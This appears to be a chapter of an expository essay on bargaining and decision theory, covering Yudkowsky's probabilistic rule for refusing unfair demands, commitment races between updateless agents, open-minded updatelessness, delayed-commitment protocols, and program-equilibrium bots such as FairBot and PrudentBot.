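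To find such bargains, Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 preparing a list of concessions, each slightly worse for both sides than the one before. The later rule uses chance instead. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. If she accepts with probability p, he averages $6p, which is less than $5 if p is below 5/6. If he demands $9, she has to accept with a probability below 5/9 to keep his average below $5.

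The general version works the same way. Let D be what the demander gets if she accepts, R what he gets if she refuses, and F what she thinks his fair payoff would be. She wants

p × D + (1 − p) × R < F, which means p < (F − R) / (D − R).

At that limit, the demander would be indifferent between a fair split and an unfair one, so she has to accept slightly less often. Yudkowsky's example is to accept an offer of q dollars with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. The demander's average falls from $5 for an even split to $4.99 if he demands $6 and $4.97 if he demands $9.

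The table shows the limits for a $10 split, alongside acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from an experiment with people.

| Demand | Accept less often than | Responder's average at the limit | How often people accept | Demander's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | (always accept) | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
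| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

Any rule more lenient than Yudkowsky's would let people gain from unfair demands. His rule also avoids the worst feature of refusing everything below $5, which is that two people who disagree by a cent about what is fair get nothing. Under his rule, someone who demands $5.01 gets it more than 99% of the time.

People refuse large demands more often than the rule requires. But participants who scored well on a test of careful reasoning refused small unfair demands too rarely. They accepted offers of $4 about 92% of the time, so demanding $6 from them earned $5.52 on average, more than the $5 from an even split.

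### Chicken and blackmail

In Chicken, the fair outcome is the shared coin, worth 2 to each driver. Suppose one driver ignores the coin and goes straight. He gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if she doesn't, so she needs

5p − 100(1 − p) < 2, which means p < 102/105.

She therefore swerves about 97% of the time. Her average payoff is about −3.8, compared with −1 if she always swerved and −100 if she never did. A crash is so bad for him that a 3% risk is enough to cancel his gain.

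The rule is much harsher on the blackmailer who demands 10 and loses 5 if he publishes. The fair outcome is that he makes no threat and gets 0, so the victim should pay with a probability below (0 + 5)/(10 + 5), or one third. This matches the earlier result that threatening a whole group is unprofitable once more than two thirds of its members refuse. A single victim can get the same protection by randomising whether she pays, if the blackmailer can read her policy.

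Readers of the 2013 post objected that one agent's utilities can't be compared with another's. The rule doesn't require such a comparison, because D, R and F are all on the demander's scale, and changing that scale's units or zero point doesn't change p. But the responder has to know the demander's payoffs and needs some way to determine F.

### When both sides are sincere

Alice and Bob, from the previous section, disagree about F. Alice thinks the fair split is 6.67 each, by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Bob thinks it is 5 for her and 10 for him, by Nash's rule. If Alice makes the demand, Bob thinks she is taking 6.67 when she is entitled to 5, so he accepts at most 5/6.67 = 75% of the time. At that rate they average 5 each, a quarter less than Alice's split would have given them, although neither is trying to exploit the other. If Bob makes the demand, Alice accepts at most two thirds of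 the time, and at that rate she averages 3.33 and he averages 6.67.

Alice loses almost nothing by insisting on her demand. Accepting Bob's split would have given her 5 for certain, barely more than she averages by holding out. Bob would have got 10 instead of 5. The agent who refuses a demand can therefore bear most of the loss from the disagreement.

In reply to the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a variant in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. Alice gets the 5 that Bob thinks she deserves, and Bob gets the 6.67 that Alice thinks he deserves. Compared with either of the two cases above, one of them does better and neither does worse. The outcome is still inefficient, because Bob could get 10 without Alice getting any less.

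The trouble with Armstrong's variant is that Alice's payoff depends only on Bob's idea of fairness, so she loses nothing by lowering what she considers fair for him. She can use this to punish or threaten him. One reader gave the name "pirates" to agents that maximise their own payoff and, when two options give them the same, choose the one that is worse for the other side. Yudkowsky's rule gives even a pirate a reason to be fair, because each step away from the fair split lowers its own payoff. Another reader worked out that if both sides choose their concessions to lose as little as possible, the result approaches Armstrong's. The penalties that give pirates a reason to be fair then shrink towards zero.

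### Demanders who don't adjust

So far the demander has chosen his best reply to the responder's policy. He may instead have decided to ask for $9 whatever her policy is. Yudkowsky would still have her accept at most 55% of the time, so that the demander averages less than $5. But she then averages about $0.55, and she would have got $1 by always accepting.

Whether to use the rule therefore depends on how likely the demander is to adjust. Suppose he reads her policy and makes the most profitable demand with probability r, and otherwise asks for $9 regardless. If she always accepts, she gets $1 in either case. If she follows the rule, she gets $5 from a demander who adjusts and about 5/9 of a dollar from one who doesn't, so the rule is better when

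5r + (5/9)(1 − r) > 1, which means r > 1/10.

If she refused every offer below $5, r would have to be above 1/5. The difference is much larger in Chicken, where never swerving for an aggressive driver makes sense only if she is 97% sure that he would have adjusted, while swerving 97% of the time makes sense if she is 49% sure. Refusing some of the time improves on the all-or-nothing policies, but her best policy still depends on her prior about the other player.

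If the demander can't tell which responders follow the rule, even a few pushovers make it worth demanding $9. With Yudkowsky's formula, he averages $4.97 from responders who follow the rule and $9 from those who always accept, so the demand beats an even split if more than about 0.7% of responders are pushovers. Yudkowsky discusses the same problem for an offer of $3. If most responders accept it 70% of the time, the proposer averages $4.90 against them, but the offer beats an even split if more than one responder in 14 accepts it 90% of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be why people are so harsh.

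Responders can protect themselves by refusing more often, though they lose the money offered each time they refuse. If a tenth of them always give way, the others have to accept the remaining $1 in less than 51% of cases to make a demand of $9 unprofitable. If more than five ninths always give way, the demand stays profitable even if the rest always refuse.

The rule deters a demander only if he can find out that this responder follows it. Yudkowsky assumes that the players have common knowledge of each other's algorithms. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests that a public reputation could partly substitute for this common knowledge, and that refusing a $4 offer 17% of the time can be seen as building a reputation for following a systematic rule. Such a reputation would be slow to build. A single response looks like weakness or stubbornness, and an observer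 would need to see a hundred or more offers to tell a responder who accepts 83% of the time from one who accepts 90% of the time.

The demander also must not be able to predict individual refusals. If he can simulate the responder's random number generator along with the rest of her program, he asks for $9 when he sees that she will accept and for $5 when he sees that she won't. He then averages 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5, or $7.22. He gets the same amount if he can ask for $9 and, after a refusal, ask for $5. A refusal therefore has to be final, even though people sometimes return with a better offer for honest reasons. Yudkowsky adds that the responder has to account for the demander's other opportunities, because refusing him does little good if he can make the same demand of someone else.

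The responder also has to be able to tell made rocks from natural ones. If she can't, she must either refuse both kinds some of the time, losing an average of 44 cents for each natural rock she meets, or give way to both, which encourages people to make more rocks.

### A greedy idea of fairness

A demander can also follow the rule himself. Suppose he thinks $9 for him and $1 for the responder is fair. If she insists on $5, by his standards she is taking five times her share, so he accepts less than a fifth of the time and she averages under $1. He is applying the same formula as she is with a different F, whether his belief is sincere or just convenient.

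Yudkowsky replies that someone who exaggerates his fair share averages less than $5 against people who think it is $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5. People who understate their own share lose too, since they settle for less than others would have given them. Yudkowsky concludes that fairness works much like a focal point. This explains why agents would keep to a shared idea of fairness once most of them had it, but the explanation would apply equally if most of them thought that proposers deserved $9.

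Yudkowsky acknowledged this gap in the 2013 post, which calls its definition of a fair outcome "magical" and asks how to use such a definition if we had one. The later article uses the Shapley value to get $5 as the fair share. The Shapley value averages what each player adds over all the orders in which they could join, and gives two equally essential players an even split. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalised the idea in 2017, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. This set is also an input, so an agent using the rule still has to decide what it is owed. The rule still works when players use different inputs, which is its main advantage over the bargaining solutions.

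In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict but finds the usual arguments for this, including these, overconfident. In related work in economics, Crawford showed in 1982 that bargainers who try to commit themselves can fail to agree if neither knows how much the other would lose by backing down, as Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. In some cases, every equilibrium of Crawford's model involves a risk of disagreement.

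Still, if refusals are final and the demander can't foresee them, the rule guarantees that his average payoff never exceeds what the responder thinks is fair, whatever he believes or has committed to doing. He can, however, reduce her payoff.

Refusing some of the time doesn't guarantee efficiency. If both sides agree about what is fair and can read each other's policies, they split the money and neither refuses. Otherwise they sometimes lose the whole surplus, and in Chicken they sometimes crash. Some loss may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky devised the rule after Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give the parties no reason to lie about their utility functions. He was trying to give up as little efficiency as possible while keeping the incentives stable.

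## Commitment races between updateless agents

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, and Alice's policy is to watch Bob and respond sensibly, so that she swerves if he goes straight and goes straight if he swerves. This policy never leads to a crash, but it lets Bob choose the outcome. If he knows her policy, he goes straight and gets 5, while she swerves and gets −1. If she had decided to go straight before looking, and Bob had responded sensibly, she would have got the 5.

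Both drivers can reason this way, and if both commit to going straight before they look, they crash. This is the commitment race from Dai's list of open problems. The choice between committing and waiting is itself a game of Chicken. Suppose two drivers who both wait toss the shared coin, which is worth 2 to each. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob waits | Bob commits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice waits | 2, 2 | −1, 5 |
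| Alice commits | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

If Alice thinks Bob will commit with probability p, she does better to commit when

5(1 − p) − 100p > 2(1 − p) − p, which means p < 1/34,

or just under 3%. If each driver puts the other's chance of committing at 2%, both commit and both lose 100, though neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic.

### Logical time

Logical time, the order in which agents' reasoning takes account of one another, determines who is first in this race. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a game of Chicken in which the other driver is a perfect predictor who moves first, and Alice sees his move before she makes hers. He has already predicted her whole policy and picked his best reply to it. If her policy is to swerve on seeing him go straight, he goes straight, but if it is to go straight regardless, he swerves. With the payoffs used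 here, she gets −1 from the first policy and 5 from the second. Her policy comes before his move in logical time, even though she moves second.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the best-known statement of the problem, *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He describes each agent as having its own timeline, along which it learns about the others and makes choices. A commitment can influence only the choices an agent makes after learning about it. But an agent can learn by thinking as well as by watching, so just thinking about an opponent can have the same effect as observing them. Guessing what Bob will do means crudely simulating him, and even considering the game's basic incentives can reveal too much. Suppose Alice works out that anyone in Bob's position would do well to commit. She now expects him to go straight, so her best reply is to swerve, and if Bob can foresee this reasoning,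 he can commit safely. Alice would have done better to commit before considering Bob's incentives.

To escape this, an agent would have to be logically updateless, meaning that neither its observations nor the conclusions of its own reasoning change its policy. In the discussion of *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one reader thought UDT could already do something similar. It would swerve for an ordinary madman but crash into an opponent who had made himself mad to exploit it, because a policy of crashing would have deterred a clever opponent from going mad. Wei Dai answered that this requires logical updatelessness. An agent that has proved that its opponent will go straight must treat that result as something its own policy may have influenced, and nobody knows how to build an agent that does this in general.

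### A race to know less

Demski argues that these races follow from the aim of UDT. A UDT agent has an advantage over agents that respond to what they learn, because its policy comes first in logical time. It can bully them, or make it pointless for them to bully it. Demski writes that UDT "wants to move first in every game", then corrects himself: a UDT agent wants the option of moving first, since deciding early has no downside if waiting is one of the options.

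Two such agents can't both have that option. They end up writing their policies at the same time without looking at each other, which Demski considers a bad way to coordinate. Each would also like to understand how the other's behaviour depends on its own, but must do so without letting what it learns influence its choice, so the two race to make the least informed decision they can.

The decision also gets harder as the time for making it shrinks. In Chicken, each driver has two actions but four policies for responding to the other driver's action. If Alice wants to respond to Bob's policy instead, she must choose an action for each of those four policies, which gives her 16 options. If Bob then wants to respond to whichever of the 16 she has chosen, he has 65,536 options to compare. Moving to a higher level would help an agent if the other stayed at its current level, but an agent that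 wants others to take its policy into account must also choose quickly and by simple, predictable reasoning.

It might help if both agents started from the same prior. Two copies of one agent do, which is why UDT coordinates so well with itself. Economists often assume that different people share a prior too, and Demski thinks this is roughly right in practice because people have spent a long time learning about the same world. But UDT agents set that learning aside. Each reasons from behind a veil of ignorance, where it can't tell which veil the other has chosen. Demski suspects that agents can't reach an equilibrium without some learning, even if that learning comes only from imagining that they play the game many times.

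### Two agents that punish bullies

Kokotajlo's essay is about "consequentialists", by which he means only agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, even those meant to exploit them. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control the others.

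In his main example, though, neither agent intends to exploit anybody. Two AI systems think about game theory, see the danger of bullies, and rewrite themselves to punish bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet years later, they go to war.

The earlier bargaining problem shows how easily this can happen. Alice asks for 6.67, a third more than the 5 Bob's rule gives her, and Bob asks for 10, which is 50% more than Alice's rule gives him. If each has irrevocably committed to punishing anyone who asks for more than their share under its own rule, neither can accept the other's explanation.

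Kokotajlo argues that capable agents might make such foolish commitments even though a human reader can see the trouble coming. The race pushes them to commit when they know less than they will later, and perhaps less than the reader does now. He compares this to the centipede game, in which a pot grows each time the players pass, but each player would rather take the larger share now than let the other do so next turn. Agents in a commitment race would all be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

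Another objection is that people seldom ruin each other over threats. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might do so more often, because a machine can bind itself by altering its code, which its opponent may be able to check. Reputation might also restrain an AI system less, especially if it doesn't expect to live among powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't make the threat binding. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself either.

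One reader pointed out that a commitment achieves nothing unless the other side learns of it. If Bob wears a blindfold, Alice gains nothing by throwing away her steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that the blindfold is a commitment too, because Bob will act on his prior whatever Alice does, and she can see that he is wearing it. If they both put on blindfolds, each again has to guess what the other will do.

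### Learning and standing firm

In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argued that no cleverer design will remove the basic difficulty. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can use it to do better, but an opponent may be able to exploit that dependence. Ignoring the information prevents this, but the agent may then act on a false belief. Soto illustrates the problem with a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that might face this bet has a reason not to work out the digit, because afterwards it would care only about its own side of the bet. But it also has ordinary reasons to learn mathematics, and it can't foresee every situation in which knowing the digit would help or hurt.

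Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, the same problem arises in that decision. Suppose Alice learns that Bob has committed to going straight, and must decide whether to act on this. If her decision depends on what she has learned, she will see that ignoring it means a crash, so she will swerve, and Bob will commit if he can predict this. Otherwise, she had settled the question beforehand, which means she was already updateless.

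Yudkowsky replied that this picture didn't match his understanding of updatelessness. An updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because it can react to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. He is supported by the fact that the policies that may depend on a piece of information include all those that ignore it, so by the agent's own prior, the best policy overall is at least as good as the best one that ignores the information. Alice can watch Bob throw away his steering wheel and go straight anyway, if that is part of her best policy. Bob could influence her in the opening example because her policy was to give way, and shutting her eyes would only have been a crude way to change that policy. The argument fails if someone penalises her for having the information, whatever she does with it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should be able to gain by this, since imposing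 the penalty would also harm the person who did it.

He had already told Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who act like idiots when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Against an agent who follows his rule of sometimes refusing unfair demands, a demander gains nothing by committing earlier. In Chicken, a driver who commits to going straight averages less than the 2 he would have got from the coin. If all drivers follow the rule and expect the others to, nobody has a reason to race.

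Soto accepted the correction about ignorance and said his frightened agent had been a caricature. The important choice is whether and how to let an action depend on a piece of information. He argued that every rule for making this choice depends on the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will choose policies that may be incompatible.

Chicken bears him out. Suppose Alice can see whether Bob has committed, and her policy is either to give way if he has or to go straight regardless. Let c be the probability that Bob commits whatever her policy is, and assume that otherwise he responds to her policy. If she gives way, he commits in either case, and she gets −1. If she stands firm, she gets 2 from the Bob who responds and −100 from the one who doesn't, so standing firm is better when

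2(1 − c) − 100c > −1, which means c < 1/34.

This is the same threshold as when Alice couldn't look at all. Similarly, Bob does better to commit if he thinks there is less than a 1/35 chance that she will stand firm. If Alice is 99% sure that Bob would respond to her policy, and Bob is 99% sure that Alice would give way, she stands firm, he commits, and they crash even though each can see the other perfectly.

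Yudkowsky's probabilistic rule lowers the stakes but still has to assume that the other side will respond to it, as Soto had argued in an earlier exchange. An opponent could punish Alice according to how far her idea of fairness is from his own, which would give her a reason to adopt his. Yudkowsky denied that capable agents would play a game in which whoever picks the higher level of sophistication gets $9. He would refuse every offer below $9 from anyone who tried, so no level of sophistication would help them. Soto agreed that a superintelligence could behave this way, but asked why most of them should. He added that the refusal would be bad luck for the refuser as well as the opponent, because the refuser loses the $1.

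DiGiovanni thinks the most important mistake in this area is believing that one's own policy determines the other side's response. Alice avoids making her policy depend on Bob's because she doesn't want him to exploit her. Bob has the same reason not to make his depend on hers, so she can't be confident that he will respond to her fair demand with a fair one. When both are updateless, they are playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each goes straight if it assigns a high prior probability to the other swerving.

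DiGiovanni doubts that Alice can count on Bob to reason so much like her that he will choose to be fair whenever she does. Even if both endorse the same decision theory, they might model the situation differently, attend to different evidence, or approximate the ideal in different ways. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and the best bargaining strategy depends on the opponent. He expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more agents will accept them. But he claims that an agent whose values make conflict seem only mildly bad could still rationally risk an aggressive demand.

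Yudkowsky may agree with most of this. Dai told him that he wasn't sure a good solution existed even in theory, and that he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into even an informal decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural issue, and that he had been describing properties a solution would need. One of those properties seems to be a policy under which early commitments gain nothing. But such a policy can discourage only agents whose choices depend on it.

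### Can capable agents take their time?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASI) would not need to hurry. An agent has to commit before it simulates the other side and reads that side's commitment, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate. Neither deadline is pressing, so the agent can think about bargaining for as long as it likes, commit, and then simulate the other side. The essay also dismisses opponents that resemble rocks with demands painted on them, because a real rock has no power, and if a more intelligent agent made the rock, the bargaining is with that agent.

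Two agents that follow this advice can still make incompatible demands, so the essay proposes commitments that limit the damage. Each side claims a share of a pie without seeing the other's claim. If the claims overlap, each side destroys whatever the other gets beyond the share it left unclaimed, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51%, each leaves the other 49%. The first round brings both down to 49%, 2 points short of their claims, so each destroys another point of the other's share. This widens both shortfalls and triggers further destruction, until both have 47%.

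When both sides claim the same share, d percent, and d is above 50, this rule leaves each of them with 200 − 3d percent. If both claim 60%, each gets only 20%, and if both claim two thirds, each gets nothing. The rule therefore protects agents that already nearly agree about what is fair. Alice and Bob, who disagree over a third of her share, would do much worse.

The essay's author lost confidence in the rest of the argument within days, for two reasons. First, an agent thinking about bargaining in general might accidentally imagine a particular opponent accurately, and so learn about that opponent before committing. Second, Alice could add an exception to her commitment, which is to give way to a rock if it became a rock before it could have known that she would make this exception. This helps her against such rocks and seems to encourage nobody to become one, since it excludes anyone who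 was counting on it. But if agents in general have reason to add this exception, becoming a rock early, before thinking about any of this, is a winning strategy after all, and agents again have a reason to hurry. The author called this second problem potentially fatal, but still thinks partial commitments might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

Kokotajlo gives different grounds for optimism, though he still treats the problem as one of his main priorities. Few real agents start out as consequentialists in his narrow sense. Evolution and culture have given people anger, pride and norms of fairness, which make bullying them less worthwhile, and AI systems may acquire similar defences from their own histories. Committing early helps only against agents who give way, and in Chicken it is a losing bet once 3% of other drivers would stand firm. He also suggests that an agent could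 put off thinking about what hostile opponents might commit to until it has a better theory of bargaining.

The 3% figure depends a lot on how bad a crash is. If each driver lost 10 instead of 100 in a crash, committing would be worthwhile until a fifth of other drivers stood firm, so the race is most tempting where conflict does little damage, or seems to one side to do little. Greater intelligence doesn't clearly help either. Soto points out that a better Go player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Agents that get better at finding ways to coordinate also get better at finding ways to claim a little more. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that superintelligences will easily coordinate on efficient outcomes without falling into such races.

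### Updating on some things but not others

A reader of Soto's argument proposed a distinction that many people find natural. An agent could be updateless about what it observes but fully updateful about what it computes. It would then pay in a counterfactual mugging decided by a real coin but refuse in one decided by a digit of pi, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking.

Such an agent gives up some value. If it can run Bob's program and finds that Bob goes straight, it treats this as a fixed fact and swerves, so Bob can bully it by having a program that is easy to read. It also takes both boxes in Drescher's problem, where it can simulate its predictor. The reader accepted these losses to avoid what he called the mess of ignoring logical facts. Soto replied that the proposal works well if everyone adopts it, but that some agents may prefer to exploit those who do. Demski has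 a similar preference for updating on logic, but is uncomfortable about treating logical and empirical facts so differently. It seems odd that Alice might go straight when she sees Bob's steering wheel fly out of the window but swerve when she deduces from his code that he will never turn it.

Macé and colleagues, who work on conflict between AI systems, instead distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan whatever new possibilities occur to it. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, then follows the plan that is best by that prior. It is correcting a prior that left something out, and it still doesn't update on its observations in the usual way.

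In their example, Alice initially believes that the other driver is a perfect predictor who will respond to her policy, so she plans to go straight whatever happens. Then she sees him go straight, which she had thought impossible. It occurs to her that some drivers are crazy and go straight no matter what. She asks how likely she should have considered this from the outset. If p is that probability, the plan of always going straight is worth 5(1 − p) − 100p with the payoffs used here, and the plan of swerving when the other goes straight is worth −1. She should therefore swerve if p is above 2/35, or about 6%. (In the original example, where a crash is less costly relative to the other outcomes, the threshold is 10%.)

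This rescues her from a commitment she made only because she hadn't thought of something. But a sane predictor can foresee it too. He goes straight to make her think of crazy drivers, she swerves, and she gets −1 instead of 5. Macé and colleagues also define a version that doesn't revise its plan when revising would let someone exploit it in this way. In this game it always goes straight, which averages −5.5 if a tenth of drivers are crazy, compared with −1 for swerving. They show that an agent can't always both follow the plan that is best by its corrected prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer that it follow the plan, which seems right as long as the corrected prior is reasonable, but their theory takes the prior as an input and gives no way to choose it.

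Open-mindedness prevents one kind of bad commitment but doesn't end the race. DiGiovanni grants that it would help an agent that had overlooked someone else's idea of fairness. But two open-minded agents that have thought of everything can still have priors that lead each to expect the other to give way. Macé and colleagues also note that an open-minded agent may want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because other agents can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which is the original reason for committing early.

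Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a more general reason to let the prior change. Suppose Omega tosses its coin once, the agent loses, and Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of that same toss. If the agent had won, Omega would have paid it $10,000 for each week in which it would have paid after losing. By the original prior, the bargain is as good in the hundredth week as in the first, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski expects many people who would happily pay once to feel like fools by the hundredth week.

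His other example, which resembles the anti-Omega, is a world of lizards that reward agents for having a policy of updating. If an agent's prior gives an even chance of landing in that world and the rewards are large enough, the agent refuses Omega on Earth, even after seeing that it is on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about whatever world it is in, and a broad prior includes many worlds like the lizards' world.

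Demski considers requiring that an agent eventually behave as if it had updated on each particular fact, while remaining updateless about recent ones. The usual objection is that any agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself so that it doesn't, but he replies that this holds only if the agent trusts its prior. If the designers of an AI system wanted it to use the human prior, and had narrowed this down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe, they would want the system to find out which was right rather than follow a compromise between the two forever. Demski thinks agents in general are in this position, because they are still working out which prior to endorse. He doesn't treat the requirement as settled, and the LessWrong reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, describes the aim only as allowing some changes in probabilities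 without fully updating on evidence. In a race, the requirement would let an agent eventually abandon a bad commitment, but an opponent who knew this might hold out until it did.

### Commitments with a delay

Boomerang is a proposal to change how agents commit without changing their decision theories. Agents register their commitments with an institution that everyone trusts to timestamp them, perhaps an international body or a blockchain. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, then reveals it afterwards. This decision may depend on what happens to another agent's commitment, but only if that commitment becomes binding first.

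Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice registers "I go straight" one second into the race, and Bob, who hasn't seen this, registers the same thing a second later. Without the protocol, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit "I withdraw if Alice doesn't". Alice isn't allowed to make her decision depend on his, so she keeps her commitment, his lapses, and they get 5 and −1. Bob could still refuse to withdraw in the hope of frightening her, but he knows he was second and only he has a safe option, so both have a reason to expect him to use it. An additional rule lets the second agent offer the first a better deal, if one exists, in return for withdrawing.

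The sealing prevents a new race. If Alice could show Bob early that she had decided to keep her commitment, she would hurry to do so, and so would he. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment. Alice might get round this by announcing her decision and giving a trusted third party the power to submit it for her, so that she never learns exactly what was in the sealed message. The proposal leaves open how to prevent this and how to stop agents from building a reputation for never withdrawing. It also works only if agents can't easily bind themselves elsewhere. An agent already in a strong position has little reason to join, so the best time to set up the institution is before anyone knows who will be strong.

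Even then, the protocol rewards whoever registers first, whether or not the resulting split is fair. It also orders commitments by when they are registered, so it can't help agents that fix their policies by reasoning about each other before either registers.

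## Agents that read each other's source code

Agents can stop their commitments from clashing by putting them in order, or by making each commitment depend on the other so that nobody has to go first. But a promise such as "I'll cooperate if you do" may not settle what happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players promise to match the other's move, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, they can't both keep their word. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, compare this to two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's, and avoid the problem by making each commitment depend on the wording of the other rather than on the move it leads to.

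In a program game, Alice and Bob each write a program, and they submit the programs at the same time. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs a move. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player can gain by submitting a different program. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

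In the 1980s, researchers found a pair of programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's CliqueBot defects and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to change.

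CliqueBots cooperate only if their programs match character for character, so an extra space or comment is enough to make two of them defect against each other. They also defect if one says "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other says "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect". Alice could give her program a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to think of them all in advance. Reading code more intelligently has also proved difficult. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code, but the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

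### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It therefore gives Bob the same incentive as CliqueBot does. He can get 3 by submitting a program that provably cooperates with FairBot, and at most 1 by submitting anything else.

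Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, though this result is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with this rule. Löb's theorem is also the reason Demski's agent did not cross the troll's bridge.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove a statement of the form "if PA proves P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. PA therefore usually can't prove such statements, even though they sound obvious. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that neither PA nor any system made by adding an axiom to PA can prove its own consistency, unless that system is inconsistent.

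Suppose PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true". If we add "P is false" to PA as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that PA doesn't prove P. This amounts to proving that adding "P is false" to PA leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. So assuming that P is false leads to a contradiction in PA, which means PA proves P.

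To apply this to two FairBots, let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument then runs as follows:

1. PA can check from the source code that if PA proves A, then B is true, and that if PA proves B, then A is true.
2. So PA can prove that if it proves both A and B, then both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each. So PA can prove that if it proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
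4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates.

Slepnev, whose proof-based UDT also acts on what it can prove, first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The argument doesn't require the two programs to be identical, so they can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms. For example, a FairBot that assumes PA is consistent cooperates with one that assumes PA is inconsistent, because the argument needs only the axioms they share.

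The result depends on which move the programs try to prove. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, the same argument with the moves swapped shows that both defect, even though their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has developed much of the recent theory, makes this point in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. The argument doesn't use the payoffs, so it would work equally well if the moves were labelled A and B. Filan compares it to a self-fulfilling prophecy, where the designer has to be careful to set up the good prophecy and not the bad one.

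An actual program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that search only for proofs up to some length still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, because many things in the world resemble such a program. Their tongue-in-cheek example is a cold virus that could mutate to make you much sicker but doesn't, which nobody thinks they should repay by infecting their friends.

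Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test and FairBot passes, but PA is too weak to prove that FairBot passes. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA can't rule out such a proof without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

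### Cooperation by simulation

Proving what a program will do may be impossible if the program is a large neural network, but running it is much easier. Alice could write a program that runs Bob's program on her program's source code and copies whatever it does. But if Bob writes the same program, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

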